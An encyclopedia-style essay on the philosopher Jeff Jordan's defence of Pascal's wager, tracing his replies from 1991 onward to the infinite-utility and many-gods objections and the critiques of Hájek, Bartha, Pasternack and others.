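# Jeff Jordan's defence of Pascal's wager

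## Pascal's argument, the two objections, and Jordan's work on them

Pascal's wager is an argument for believing in God based on what a person stands to gain or lose by believing, not on evidence that God exists. Blaise Pascal, a French mathematician who helped to found the theory of probability, worked it out in notes for a book he did not live to finish. The notes appeared in 1670 as the *Pensées*. The argument also matters outside religion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* quotes the philosopher Ian Hacking calling it "the first well-understood contribution to decision theory", the study of rational choice. Two objections have troubled its defenders most. The first is that the infinite reward Pascal promises wrecks his calculation, and the second is that gods besides the Christian one might offer the same reward. Jeff Jordan, a philosopher at the University of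 Delaware, has defended the wager against both since 1991, but has changed his mind about how much of it to keep.

### Pascal's reasoning

Anselm, Aquinas and Descartes had tried to prove that God exists. Pascal thought arguments could not settle the question ("Reason can decide nothing here") and asked which side was the better bet. Jordan (1998), in *Pascal's wager revisited*, explains the difference by distinguishing two kinds of reason. An epistemic reason for a proposition is a reason to think it true or likely, while a pragmatic reason is a reason to think that believing it would be beneficial. The wager is a pragmatic argument, so even if it succeeds, it does not change the probability that God exists.

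Pascal wrote the wager passage on both sides of two pieces of paper, with erasures and insertions running in all directions. Commentators disagree about how many arguments it contains, and Jordan counts at least three.

The simplest version of Pascal's argument uses no probabilities. Pascal writes, "If you gain, you gain all; if you lose, you lose nothing." If God exists, the person who wagered for him does better than the one who did not, and if God does not exist, the two end up equally well off. But a person who lives a religious life does lose something, by giving up pleasures and perhaps by believing a falsehood, and Pascal has an imagined opponent reply at once that "I may perhaps wager too much".

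To answer him, Pascal has to weigh the stake against the prize, using what decision theorists now call expected utility. A utility is a number for how much a person values an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. Suppose a game costs one dollar to play and pays three if a fair coin lands heads. The player finishes either two dollars ahead or one dollar behind. If every dollar counts the same, the expected utility of playing is (1/2 × 2) + (1/2 × −1) = 1/2. Not playing has an expected utility of 0, so one should play. If the game paid only two dollars, playing would also have an expected utility of 0, and it would not matter either way.

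Pascal's even-odds version is this game with lives in place of dollars. The player stakes one life, with equal chances of winning and losing. He might play for a prize of two lives and would be imprudent to refuse a prize of three, and the prize on offer is an eternity. The argument's weak point is its assumption of even odds, which Hacking called "a monstrous premiss". Not knowing whether something is true does not make its probability a half. A lottery ticket, for example, either wins or loses, but nobody puts its chance of winning that high. Thomas Morris, another philosopher who has written on the wager, defends even odds for someone who has evidence on both sides and finds it balanced, but this saves the argument only for such a person.

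The version that most philosophers now mean by "Pascal's wager" does not assume that the probability of God's existence is one-half. Let p be the probability that God exists, and let f₁, f₂ and f₃ be any finite values.

| | God exists (p) | God does not exist (1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f₁ |
| Wager against God | f₂ | f₃ |

Wagering for God has an expected utility of (p × ∞) + ((1 − p) × f₁), which is infinite. Wagering against has an expected utility of (p × f₂) + ((1 − p) × f₃), which is finite. The first is greater however small p is, provided it is not zero.

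A finite prize shows why p drops out. Suppose a religious life lowers utility by about ten units and the chance that God exists is one in a million. A salvation worth five million units then adds only five to the expected utility, so the bet is a bad one. A salvation worth twenty million adds twenty, so the bet is good. For any positive probability and any finite loss, some finite prize is large enough to make the bet good, and an infinite prize is larger still. Only a probability of exactly zero blocks the reasoning, since by the usual convention zero times infinity is zero. The wager therefore applies to someone who thinks God very unlikely, but not to a strict atheist, who puts the probability at zero. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Pragmatic Arguments and Belief in God*, Jordan compares this version to a trump card, which a theist can still play after losing the argument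 over the evidence.

It is doubtful that Pascal meant the wager to work at any positive probability, however small. Joshua Golding (1996), in *Jordan, ed., Gambling on God*, a review of an anthology on the wager, accuses Hacking and others of misreading him on this point. Golding grants that on Pascal's principles the expected value of belief is infinite for any positive probability. But he points out that Pascal turned to questions of value only because he held that the evidence for and against God was equal. Pascal brought in infinity to answer the objection that the stake was too high even at fifty-fifty, and nobody in the passage objects that God is improbable. However, Pascal goes on to say that one should still bet if only one chance among a great many were favourable, so he almost certainly saw that his conclusion holds at worse odds. The fairest reading may be that he had an argument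 that works at low probabilities but needed only one that works at even odds. The difference matters for Jordan because a wager that breaks a tie in the evidence is much easier to defend than one that overrules the evidence.

Near the end of the passage, Pascal adds that the believer will also "gain in this life" by becoming honest, humble and generous. If so, the believer is better off whether or not God exists, and belief is no longer a gamble. Jordan's later defence relies heavily on this idea.

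Pascal did not suppose that people can believe whatever they choose. When his opponent protests that he is made in such a way that he cannot believe, Pascal tells him to behave as believers do, taking holy water and having masses said, until belief follows. Wagering for God thus means adopting and maintaining a way of living that tends to produce belief. Jordan describes a similar procedure in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. A person can accept a proposition, assenting to it and using it as a premise in deliberation, without yet believing it. Acting on what one has accepted is a common way of coming to believe it.

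### The two objections

The first objection relies on the fact that half of infinity is still infinity. Suppose a person tosses a coin and wagers for God only if it lands heads. This is a mixed strategy, in which a chance event decides which act the person performs. It gives a one-half chance of an infinite expected utility, so its expected utility is also infinite, no lower than that of wagering for God outright. The same is true if the person uses a die or a lottery ticket. Antony Duff in 1986 and Alan Hájek in 2003 concluded that the argument is invalid, although several of its other critics, including Hacking, had conceded that it was valid. Even a person who ignores Pascal and goes out for a hamburger has some small chance of ending up a believer, and that chance multiplied by infinity is infinite. If every act has infinite expected utility, a person cannot choose between them by expected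 utility. Edward McClennen raised the more basic objection that standard decision theory does not allow infinite utilities, and Jordan came to agree with him.

The many-gods objection is that Pascal's table leaves out most of the possibilities. It has one column for the God of Catholic Christianity and one for everything else, but "everything else" includes other gods who might reward their own followers without end. The eighteenth-century French philosopher Denis Diderot wrote, "An Imam could reason just as well this way." J. L. Mackie added Anabaptists, Mormons and the worshippers of Kali and Odin, and James Cargile showed how easily one can invent more by imagining, for each real number, a god who prefers contemplating that number to any other activity. If each of these gods has some positive probability, belief in each has infinite expected utility, and the beliefs exclude one another.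 What Jordan calls a deviant deity, such as a god who saves only unbelievers, is worse for Pascal because it would put an infinite value in the row for wagering against. Duncan, in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, reports that perhaps the most common view of the wager is that this objection is decisive. The objection relies on the same arithmetic as the coin toss, since an absurdly unlikely god ties with a likely one only because a small chance of infinity counts for as much as a large chance.

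### Believing without enough evidence

The two objections are worth answering only if pragmatic reasons can legitimately influence what we believe. W. K. Clifford, a Victorian mathematician and philosopher, held that believing anything on insufficient evidence is always wrong, because it makes people credulous and harms their society. Philosophers call the general position evidentialism. In his book *Pascal's Wager*, Jordan (2006) sets out to oppose at least its strictest form. According to Duncan's (2008) review of the book in *Mind*, Jordan accepts a non-absolute evidentialism, which he calls "defeasible evidentialism", and argues that pragmatic reasons are compatible with it.

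Jordan's encyclopedia entry draws a closely related distinction between Strong and Weak Evidentialism. Strong Evidentialism holds that one ought to believe a proposition if, and only if, believing it fits one's evidence. Weak Evidentialism drops the "only if", so one must still believe a proposition that the evidence favours, but pragmatic reasons may decide when the evidence is evenly divided.

Jordan argues for preferring the weak rule with what he calls the Duty Argument. Its first premise is that nobody is irrational, all things considered, in doing what morality requires. Its second is that morality could require someone to form a belief without adequate evidence. It follows that forming such a belief could be rational, all things considered. The second premise is the crucial one, and Jordan supports it with cases. In one, powerful extraterrestrials will destroy the Earth unless their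 captive acquires a belief for which he has no good evidence, and they supply a pill that produces it. In another, a patient who is about to have a boil lanced knows that people who expect pain tend to feel more of it, and so forms the unsupported belief that the procedure will be painless.

It is hard to deny that the captive should swallow the pill, but an evidentialist can deny that the pill makes his new belief reasonable. Jordan can accept that reply, because his 1998 paper had already distinguished whether a proposition is rational to believe from whether it is rational to get oneself to believe it, and the wager requires only the latter. But then the two sides disagree less than they seem to, and the cases show only that exceptions are possible. Whether religious belief is one of them depends on the stakes, so the argument again rests on the decision matrix.

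Jordan opened a 2008 essay with a gentler example, in which a castaway builds a bonfire though he has no evidence that any ship or plane is near. He is plainly right to build it, but he can do so without believing that rescue is coming. Like the previous example, this one therefore supports acting on a possibility more directly than believing in it.

Weak Evidentialism also limits when a theist can rely on Pascal's wager. If the evidence is against God's existence, the rule requires disbelief, so a theist who wagers anyway breaks it. The rule does permit a wager when the evidence is balanced, which Golding thinks is the situation Pascal had in mind. According to the summaries on Internet Infidels' *Jeffrey Jordan*, a page collecting his online essays, Jordan also thinks this is the situation in which pragmatic belief in God may be permissible.

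### Jordan's papers and *Gambling on God*

Jordan's first paper on the wager, published in 1991 in the *International Philosophical Quarterly*, dealt with the many-gods objection. Jordan (1993), in *Pascal's Wager and the Problem of Infinite Utilities*, took up the objection about infinite utility. He kept the infinite reward and added a rule for choosing among acts that all have infinite expected utility. By 1998 he was advising defenders of the wager to give up infinite utility. His 2006 book brings this work together, with a chapter on each objection and one on the ethics of belief. It argues for a wager taken from William James, which counts the benefits that belief brings in this life. Duncan rejected the book's main argument but recommended it as the place to start for the state of the debate.

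*Gambling on God* (Jordan 1994), an anthology of nine essays on the wager, appeared between the early papers. Golding called it long overdue and, as far as he knew, the first collection of its kind. Two essays were reprints, Hacking's 1972 analysis of the wager's logic and a 1945 historical essay by John Ryan, which Jordan abridged. Richard Foley's essay reworked part of an earlier book, and those by George Schlesinger and Jordan drew largely on older material. Golding judged the essays by Philip Quinn, McClennen and Roy Sorensen to be wholly new.

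Ryan looked for forerunners of the wager in Plato, the early Christian writers Arnobius and Lactantius, and Thomas More. Golding disagreed, arguing that Arnobius had given pragmatic arguments for religious conduct and for belief in an afterlife, but that nobody before Pascal had given one for believing that God exists. This may give Pascal too much credit, since James Franklin has more recently pointed to striking parallels in Sirmond (1637) and Chillingworth (1638).

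Foley argued that practical considerations can properly influence belief when the stakes are very high, and that they already shape what people count as evidence, as when scientists prefer the simpler theory. Morris argued that people can accept some of the evidence for Christianity only after making the leap of faith, and that the wager helps them make it. Golding thought that hope, or a generally favourable attitude, might serve as well as belief.

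Quinn and Schlesinger took up the moral complaints. One is that if God denies eternal happiness to honest unbelievers, a person who wagers on him seems to be cooperating with an injustice. Quinn replied that God owes nobody infinite bliss and so wrongs nobody by giving it to some, and Golding found this adequate. Schlesinger answered the charge that the wager appeals to greed by saying that greed for salvation is noble. Golding gave the better answer that the end believers hope for is infinitely good as well as infinitely happy, so Pascal could appeal to an unselfish reader by speaking of its goodness instead. McClennen and Sorensen, whose essays close the volume, disagreed about infinite utility. McClennen could make no sense of it within the standard framework of decision theory, while Sorensen held that the theory must find some way to accommodate it, though he did not know how.

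One of the two gaps Golding noticed is that no essay examined Pascal's premise that the choice is forced. This omission especially weakens Quinn's essay, which treats belief and disbelief as both permissible when the evidence is balanced. An agnostic will say that balanced evidence calls for suspending judgment, and Pascal can answer only by insisting that suspending judgment is already wagering against God. His argument depends on this claim because his table has no third row for the agnostic.

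No contributor adequately explained why belief should be necessary for infinite bliss, or why it should even make it more likely. The whole difference between the two rows of the table depends on this. If God rewards people regardless of what they believed, f₂ is also infinite, and a person who wagers for God gains nothing that the unbeliever will not also receive.

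## Infinite utility: from an added rule in 1993 to a finite wager in 1998

At first Jordan kept infinite utility, and in his 1993 paper he added a rule for choosing among acts with infinite expected utility. Suppose one act has a 0.5 chance of bringing an infinite reward and another has a 0.001 chance. Both have infinite expected utility, though anyone who wanted the reward would choose the first. As Duncan reports, the rule in Jordan's 2006 book is that one should take the act most likely to bring the reward, other things being equal. This rule also excludes the coin toss, because tossing a coin halves the chance of salvation.

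Hell is a harder problem. If an act has a good chance of heaven and a remote chance of hell, its expected utility is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. The likelier-act rule does not help, because it depends only on the chance of the reward.

The added rule may also be unnecessary, because one can treat an infinite reward as the limit of larger and larger finite ones. However large the reward N is, an act with a 0.5 chance of it is worth 500 times as much as an act with a 0.001 chance, so the first act is better without the rule. The same method can sometimes work when hell is included. If heaven is worth N and hell −N, an act with a 0.5 chance of heaven and a 0.001 chance of hell is worth 0.499N, which grows without limit as N grows. But if hell is worth −N², the act's value eventually falls without limit, and the wager doesn't determine which value for hell is right.

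A defender of the wager could instead leave the remote chance of hell out of the calculation. But a naturalist, who thinks that nothing exists beyond nature, considers God a remote possibility and could leave God out for the same reason. The defender would need a probability cut-off that excludes hell but keeps God, and such a cut-off seems hard to justify. Expected utility is also a doubtful guide to a single bet. A casino can rely on averages because it takes thousands of bets, but a person can wager their life only once.

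### Why Jordan gave up infinite utility

Decision theorists answer the doubt about single bets by proving that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms of consistency can be described as maximising expected utility. This justifies the rule even for a single choice, but only for people whose preferences satisfy the axioms.

McClennen showed that infinite utility conflicts with the monotonicity axiom. If a person prefers one prize to another, the axiom requires the person to prefer whichever gamble gives the better chance of the better prize. When the better prize has infinite utility, a 0.5 chance and a 0.001 chance of it have the same expected utility, so a person who goes by expected utility must be indifferent between them. In *Pascal's wager revisited*, Jordan concluded that such a person has to violate either the axiom or the rule of maximising expected utility. A person who adopts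 the likelier-act rule in effect chooses the axiom. But if a good chance of heaven and a poor one have the same expected utility, it is unclear why Pascal's reader should consider expected utility at all.

Like monotonicity, the axiom of continuity fails, as Bartha (2007) points out in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*. Continuity requires that if one outcome ranks between two others, some gamble on the outer two is exactly as good as the middle one. Suppose the three are worth infinity, 1 and 0. Any positive chance of the first makes the gamble infinitely valuable, and without that chance it is worth 0, so no gamble is worth 1.

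Jordan considered replying that every version of decision theory is controversial, and that a theory built for finite utilities could hardly be expected to handle infinite ones. But a defender who abandons the standard theory needs another reason to maximise expected utility. The law of large numbers, by which average results approach the expected value over many trials, does not provide one, because the wager is a single bet. Jordan thought finding such a reason would be so hard that defenders should give up infinite utility.

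In the same paper, Jordan answered two recent objections. Gregory Mougin and Elliott Sober had imagined a theology on which atheists go to heaven and theists to hell. If this theology has any positive probability, atheism also has infinite expected utility. They concluded that the wager is fragile, meaning that a slight change in a background assumption overturns its conclusion. Jordan replied that if there are infinite utilities, no decision is fragile. Suppose there is a remote chance that opening an umbrella brings infinite harm, and a remote chance that not opening it does too. Both acts then have an expected utility of minus infinity, and only changing a probability to zero would alter this. That is true, but it is a better argument against infinite utility than for the wager, since it leaves a person unable to decide whether to open an umbrella. Jordan's other reply was to assign invented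 theologies a probability of zero.

Graham Oppy objected that the wager shows at most that an atheist should change some belief, not which one. The atheist could become a theist, or remain an atheist and adopt the theology that rewards atheism. Jordan answered that changing one belief can disturb others. A person could adopt what he calls a live hypothesis without revising many other beliefs, and he thought theism, unlike Druidism, was live for many people. He argued that if two changes are about equally prudent, a person should choose the less disruptive one. However, adding one strange belief about the afterlife might disrupt a lifelong atheist's beliefs less than converting would. Jordan admitted that which beliefs are standard is an empirical matter.

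### The finite wager

In a finite wager, salvation has a very large but finite value, so probabilities affect the result. Suppose salvation is worth 1,000,000 units of utility, belief lowers utility by 10 whatever turns out to be true, and the chance of a god who rewards belief is 0.001. Suppose also that there might be a god who gives the same reward only to unbelievers.

| Chance of a god who rewards only unbelief | Expected reward for belief | Expected reward for unbelief | Cost of belief | Net gain from belief |
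|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 1,000 | 500 | 10 | 490 |
| 0.002 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 10 | −1,010 |

In general, let p be the chance of the god who rewards belief, d the chance of the one who rewards unbelief, V the value of salvation and c the disutility of belief. Belief is the better bet when (p − d) × V is greater than c. In the first row, any prize above 20,000 is enough. In the second, no prize is enough, and a larger one makes belief a worse bet. An infinite prize would produce a tie in both rows. A finite prize therefore determines which bet is better where an infinite one does not, but the better bet may be unbelief.

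Mougin and Sober had already argued that if the two prizes are equal, theism is the better bet only if Pascal's theology is more probable than its rival, and that someone who thinks God very unlikely may not believe it is. In his answer, Jordan assumes that the rival theology has zero probability or offers much less than theism does. He suggested that a god who rewards and punishes contrary to our sense of fairness is untrustworthy, and so not "a stable object of utility". But distrust is a reason to think the reward less likely, not less valuable, so it lowers d, and we still have to compare d with p.

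Jordan admitted that the finite wager would persuade fewer people than the infinite one, and sorted its possible audience into six classes.

| Class | Probability that God exists | Infinite wager | Finite wager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity theist | 1 | Redundant | Redundant |
| Convinced theist | Between 0.5 and 1 | Redundant | Redundant |
| Parity agnostic | 0.5 | Applies | Applies |
| Indeterminate agnostic | No definite value | Applies | Applies |
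| Convinced atheist | Between 0 and 0.5 | Applies | Applies to some |
| Nonsensical atheist | 0 | Does not apply | Does not apply |

For the indeterminate agnostic, who assigns no probability to God's existence and so cannot calculate expected utility, Jordan relied on weak dominance. An act weakly dominates another if it is at least as good in every case and better in at least one. But if belief is worse than unbelief when God does not exist, even by 10 units, it does not weakly dominate unbelief. Jordan's argument therefore works for this agnostic only if belief is at least as good as unbelief in this life, which he later argued it is.

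Jordan thought the finite wager could persuade the upper third of convinced atheists and some of the middle third, but not the bottom third. *Waging War on Pascal's Wager* (Hájek 2003) objected that he had no basis for these thirds because he had given no figure for the value of salvation. The arithmetic supports this objection. If salvation is worth 1,000,000, belief requires a sacrifice of 10 and there is no rival god, then belief has the higher expected utility at any probability above one in 100,000, which includes almost all of the bottom third. If salvation is worth only 100, the probability would have to be above one in ten.

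Jordan saw other advantages in a finite prize. Bets on many unlikely gods no longer tie in expected utility, and the afterlife need not be an endless series of moments, so the wager also suits believers who think of heaven as outside time. He considered the finite wager as robust as many everyday prudential decisions and compared it with the case for acting on global warming.

Jordan also considered keeping the prize infinite by using hyperreal numbers, which extend the real numbers to include infinite numbers and infinitesimals (numbers greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number). Half of an infinite hyperreal is smaller than the whole, so a coin toss for heaven would be worth less than wagering outright. He had three doubts. Hyperreals would require a non-standard decision theory, nobody knew how to measure an infinitesimal probability, and an argument meant for everyone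 should be one that "one's grocer" could use. The last doubt is the weakest, since a grocer doesn't need a theory of numbers to think that half a chance of heaven is worse than a whole one.

### Hájek's dilemma

When Hájek calls the wager invalid, he means that its conclusion does not follow even if God has a positive probability, the table of outcomes is correct and a rational person maximises expected utility. The coin toss alone shows this. In 1983 the decision theorist Richard Jeffrey had noted that a 0.99 chance and a 0.01 chance of heaven have the same expected utility. In 1986 Duff extended the point to every course of action, since nothing a person does can make it certain that he will never come to believe.

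Hájek develops Duff's argument by specifying that the probabilities are those of the person choosing. He adds that on many accounts a rational person gives zero probability only to contradictions, so even a practising devil worshipper must allow some chance of ending up a believer. He also argues that a person whose coin lands tails still has infinite expected utility whatever he does next, which answers the objection that this person is back where he started and should now wager for God. *Mixed Strategies Can't Evade Pascal's Wager* explains that an unbeliever could roll a die with a great many sides and probably avoid the trouble of acquiring belief.

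Hájek then looked for valid versions of the wager. He wanted salvation to outweigh every earthly good at any positive probability, while a smaller chance of wagering for God would still mean a smaller expected utility. He found four ways to do this:

- **Surreal numbers.** The mathematician John Conway's surreal numbers include infinite numbers that obey ordinary arithmetic. If salvation is worth the infinite number ω, a coin toss for it is worth about ω/2, which is less. But if God's probability is the infinitesimal 1/ω, the expected reward is only 1, and a modest cost outweighs it.
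- **Two kinds of value.** A person compares acts by their heavenly value and considers earthly value only to break ties, as a dictionary orders words by their first letter before their second. Any increase in the chance of salvation then outweighs any earthly loss.
- **Long-run averages.** Heaven gives one unit of happiness per unit of time for ever, so its average is 1. An earthly life followed by nothing has an average of 0, because its total is divided by an ever longer time.
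- **A large finite value.** Salvation is worth enough to make the bet good for the most sceptical person who will ever live, leaving aside those who give God a zero or infinitesimal probability.

The large finite value resolves Jordan's worry about the bottom third, but only because Hájek's table has a single god. If a god who rewards unbelief is more probable, raising that value does not help.

Hájek argues that none of the four reformulations fits Pascal's view of salvation. Pascal thought salvation was the best thing possible, and wrote that adding one to infinity "adds nothing to it". Ordinary infinity has this property, but halving it also leaves it unchanged, so deciding by coin toss has the same expected utility as wagering outright. The reformulations make half a chance of salvation worse than a whole one, but they also allow for something better than salvation, such as ω + 1, a third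 and higher kind of value, an average of 2, or a slightly larger finite prize. Hájek concludes that any version of the wager will be either invalid or unable to treat salvation as the greatest possible good.

In his 2006 book, Jordan discusses Hájek and defends the likelier-act rule. Duncan gives a case in which a dissolute life takes the place of the coin toss. Such a life might one day lead to a genuine conversion, so Duncan asks why anyone should go to church in the hope of coming to believe. By Jordan's rule, one should choose whichever is more likely to bring the reward. Jordan also argues that some logically possible propositions deserve zero probability, but that argument does not help here, because dissolute people do sometimes convert and a fair coin lands heads half the time.

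The rule defeats the coin toss. Hájek had already discussed the same principle in Schlesinger's work. He called it plausible but pointed out that Pascal never stated it, so adding it produces a new argument rather than making Pascal's own valid. Jordan can accept this, since he wants an argument that works. But he still has to explain why someone should follow expected utility until it produces a tie and then turn to a different rule.

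The finite wager avoids this difficulty. In the example where belief gains 490, tossing a coin to decide gains only 245, so wagering outright is better. But the finite wager accepts the other side of Hájek's dilemma, because a prize larger than salvation is always conceivable. That matters little if the only objection is that Pascal would have disagreed. Jordan's own account of heaven in 1998 poses a greater difficulty. It describes an endless life in which every moment is as happy as the one before and happiness never loses its value, and no finite number is large enough to represent the value of such a life.

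A defender could say that human beings can value even an endless heaven only finitely. Hájek considers this reply and asks why God would have created people with such a limit. Whatever the theological answer, a person with this limit should still bet according to it. The finite wager therefore escapes the dilemma as practical advice, though not as a faithful version of Pascal's argument.

### Later repairs to infinite utility

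Bartha found a way to justify the likelier-act rule while keeping the prize infinite. He compares outcomes by what a person would give up for a chance of them, rather than by assigning salvation a number. Salvation is infinitely valuable relative to an earthly good if the person would give up that good for any chance of salvation, however small, even if they would get some worse earthly outcome should the gamble fail. On a scale where salvation counts as 1, every earthly outcome counts as 0. If the probability that God exists is p, wagering for God scores p, tossing a coin to decide scores p/2 and wagering against God scores 0.

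Bartha proves that a person can consistently choose by these scores while keeping all the standard axioms except continuity. The likelier-act rule then follows from a general theory and no longer has to be added to break ties. He can also include hell without subtracting infinity from infinity. He makes damnation the zero point and assumes that nobody would accept any risk of hell to exchange an earthly life for heaven. Heaven and ordinary life then both score 1. If God damns unbelievers, belief scores 1 and unbelief scores 1 − p, so Bartha doesn't need to drop a remote chance of hell.

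But Bartha's solution makes the wager less persuasive. Pascal argued from the value of heaven to what a person should prefer, whereas Bartha starts with a person who already prefers any chance of heaven to any earthly good. Bartha himself says that the task is now for Pascal to make sense of his own preferences, not to convince everyone else. An unbeliever who would not give up everything for a one-in-a-billion chance of heaven can reject the wager without contradicting himself.

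Others returned to non-standard numbers. Herzberg (2011), in *Hyperreal Expected Utilities and Pascal's Wager*, proved a version of the expected-utility theorem for hyperreal numbers, which gives a foundation to the kind of non-standard decision theory that Jordan had preferred to avoid. Chen and Rubio (2020), in *Surreal Decisions*, did the same for surreal numbers. They credit Herzberg with a model in which adding to salvation does not improve it but halving the chance of salvation makes the bet worse, a combination Hájek thought impossible. But they doubt that salvation has to be unimprovable, since salvation plus an apple may well be better than salvation alone.

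In their system ω − ω is 0, so a 0.9 chance of heaven with a 0.1 chance of hell is worth 0.8ω, and the reverse is worth −0.8ω. They also explain why a wager with a finite prize cannot describe someone who would not trade any chance of salvation for money. Theresa, an imaginary believer, gives Odin a probability of 0.6 and Ra 0.4, and expects the same infinite reward from whichever god is real. No amount of money would make her switch to Ra. If salvation were worth 1,000,000, the two bets would differ by 200,000, and she would switch for any larger payment.

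However, the wager still depends on the evidence even when the prize is infinite. Chen and Rubio imagine three gods: Zeus, who saves only his own followers, Athena, who saves everyone, and Apollo, who saves only atheists. If their probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, following Zeus is the best bet, but if they are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, the best bet is atheism. The best choice also changes with the probabilities in the earlier example if salvation is worth ω instead of 1,000,000. Belief gains 0.0005ω − 10 when the god who rewards unbelief has a probability of 0.0005, and loses 0.001ω + 10 when the probability is 0.002.

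## Many gods: from the replies of the 1990s to the 2006 book and its critics

If the best bet depends on how probable each god is, a defender of the wager has to decide which gods deserve any probability. Jordan has given several answers since 1991. He came to prefer a wager in which the gods cancel out and the choice depends on the benefits that belief brings in this life.

### The ecumenical wager

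In his 1991 paper, Jordan argued that the wagerer should choose the most likely god, even though belief in any of them has infinite expected utility. According to Golding, Jordan's 1994 essay in *Gambling on God* distinguishes three versions of the many-gods objection, two of which amount to the same challenge, that Pascal ignored infinitely many possible gods and that anyone who includes them cannot tell which to believe in. Here Jordan replied instead that a god can be possible without having any probability, so belief in a merely possible god has no expected value and Pascal was entitled to leave such gods out.

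The other version uses gods who do have some probability, such as the God of Judaism or of Islam. Jordan conceded that this version partly succeeds, because it prevents Pascal from showing that one should be a Christian. Pascal may still show that one should be a theist of some kind. Jordan calls this weaker argument the ecumenical wager, and a table with two gods illustrates it.

| | A god saves only Christians | A god saves only Muslims | No god exists |
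|---|---|---|---|
| Become a Christian | ∞ | Finite | Finite |
| Become a Muslim | Finite | ∞ | Finite |
| Become neither | Finite | Finite | Finite |

Christianity and Islam both have infinite expected utility, and unbelief does not. The table therefore gives a reason to adopt one of the two religions, but no reason to prefer Christianity to Islam.

Golding objected that God might save everyone, which would make the expected utility of unbelief infinite too. Jordan had dismissed this possibility in a footnote because, he said, most people see no reason to think atheism or agnosticism could bring an infinite reward. Golding thought this was false. Theists conceive of God as perfectly good, and some as all-forgiving, so many would allow some chance that he saves at least some unbelievers. Golding thought the open-minded agnostics whom the wager addresses would certainly allow it.

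Duncan gives theists the good reply that unbelief is still the riskier bet. Suppose there is a 0.2 chance of a god who saves everyone, a 0.1 chance of one who saves only Christians and a 0.1 chance of one who saves only Muslims. A Christian or a Muslim then has a 0.3 chance of salvation, and an unbeliever has a 0.2 chance. But all three options have infinite expected utility, so the reply works only with the likelier-act rule, and anyone who adopts that rule should also use it to choose between religions. The wager then stays ecumenical only for someone who finds the established religions equally probable, and for anyone else it leads back to Jordan's 1991 advice.

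Jordan most needs to exclude a god who saves only unbelievers, because such a god gives unbelief a chance of salvation that belief lacks. He traced the idea to Leslie Stephen, who used it against Pascal in 1898, though Hume had already imagined a deity who favoured philosophical sceptics.

### Probability zero

Jordan tried to exclude him by denying that every logically possible proposition has a positive probability. In *On Joining the Ranks of the Faithful*, Jordan (2008) says it is logically possible that he had no parents, that human beings do not exist, or that no living human body is his, but he thinks it would be absurd for him to give any of these a positive probability.

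One might object that only necessary falsehoods have an objective probability of zero, and that a person's own probabilities should match the objective ones. Jordan answered with Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. The conjecture is either necessarily true or necessarily false, so its objective probability is one or zero. But someone who does not know which can reasonably assign it a probability in between.

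These examples show at most that a probability of zero is sometimes reasonable. Jordan has overwhelming evidence that he had parents, and nobody has evidence of that kind against a god who rewards sceptics. In his 2006 book he also pointed out that people tossing a coin are right to ignore the chance that it will land on its edge. But they ignore it because little depends on the toss. They would consider that chance if an edge landing meant losing everything, and in the wager an eternity is at stake.

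Giving a hypothesis probability zero also prevents a person from learning that it is true. Ordinary updating multiplies a hypothesis's prior probability by a factor that reflects how well it predicted the evidence. If the prior is one in a million and the evidence is a million times more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, the probability rises to about a half. But a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. A person who gave zero probability to a god who saves those who avoid cracks in the pavement could not come to believe in this god by updating, even if he appeared in the sky and explained whom he saves. Anyone who would change their mind in that case should have started with a very small probability instead.

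The other problem concerns betting. A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person considers acceptable but that together guarantee a loss. Jordan allowed that his view might expose people to a "semi-Dutch book", in which they cannot win and might lose. For example, someone who is certain that a god does not exist should be willing to stake everything on that god's non-existence for nothing in return. Jordan replied that this is a danger only if there are Dutch bookies about, and that a bookie would have to be almost omniscient. However, decision theorists mostly use Dutch books to test whether a person's probabilities are consistent, and no bookie has to exist for that. Jordan used a similar test in the same essay. He believed Goldbach's conjecture but did not give it probability one, citing as evidence that he would not risk everything on it for no gain. Few people would take such a bet on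 the non-existence of a god who rewards sceptics, so by this test most people do not give that probability one either.

### The backing of a living tradition

Even if some possibilities deserve a probability of zero, Jordan needs a reason to include invented gods among them. In 2006 he argued that invented gods do not "enjoy the backing of a living tradition", as Pasternack (2012) reports in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*. Generations of inquirers have examined the claims of the established religions, and Jordan considers these inquirers our epistemic peers, people whose judgment deserves weight alongside our own. Nobody has examined the god of the pavement cracks in this way, so Jordan calls him "maximally implausible" and removes him from the decision matrix.

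Pasternack answers that earlier thinkers may have matched us in intelligence but not in knowledge. Aquinas could reason as well as Newton, but Newton knew the principle of inertia, which undermines one of Aquinas's arguments for God. For centuries, traditions also preserved the beliefs that demons spread disease and that the stars are glimmers of heaven. Pasternack concludes that long examination by itself counts for little, and that it will count for least with atheists and agnostics, whom the wager is supposed to persuade.

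He prefers to use the requirements of decision theory to exclude gods. A trickster such as the Norse god Loki might reward one worshipper and turn away the next on a whim. Nobody can say what a person would gain by choosing him, so he cannot have a column in the decision table. Believers and unbelievers can both accept this restriction, which doesn't require giving Loki a probability of zero. But it does not exclude a god who reliably saves sceptics.

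Saka (2001), in *Pascal's Wager and the Many Gods Objection*, drew on epistemology and anthropology to attack Jordan's restriction to traditional religions. His article in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Pascal's Wager about God*, gives an example that meets the restriction. In one kind of atheistic Buddhism, a person attains nirvana only by clearing the mind, and a mind occupied with belief in God is not clear. If nirvana is as valuable as heaven, theism has a rival with a living tradition behind it. Jordan could widen his conclusion to recommend any established religion, theistic or not. That would still count against a secular life, but it would no longer be an argument for believing in God.

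Jordan's later chapter *The Wager and William James* (2018) allowed wagerers to consider only "live hypotheses". In James's terms, as Jordan explains elsewhere, a hypothesis is live for people who find it appealing and have no compelling evidence against it. Duncan replied that anyone with some evidence for a hypothesis should give it a positive probability, whether or not it appeals to them. Golding had made a more basic point against Morris and Quinn in 1996, distinguishing the beliefs a person could adopt from the states of the world that might obtain. An atheist could benefit from the existence of a god who saves atheists without believing in that god.

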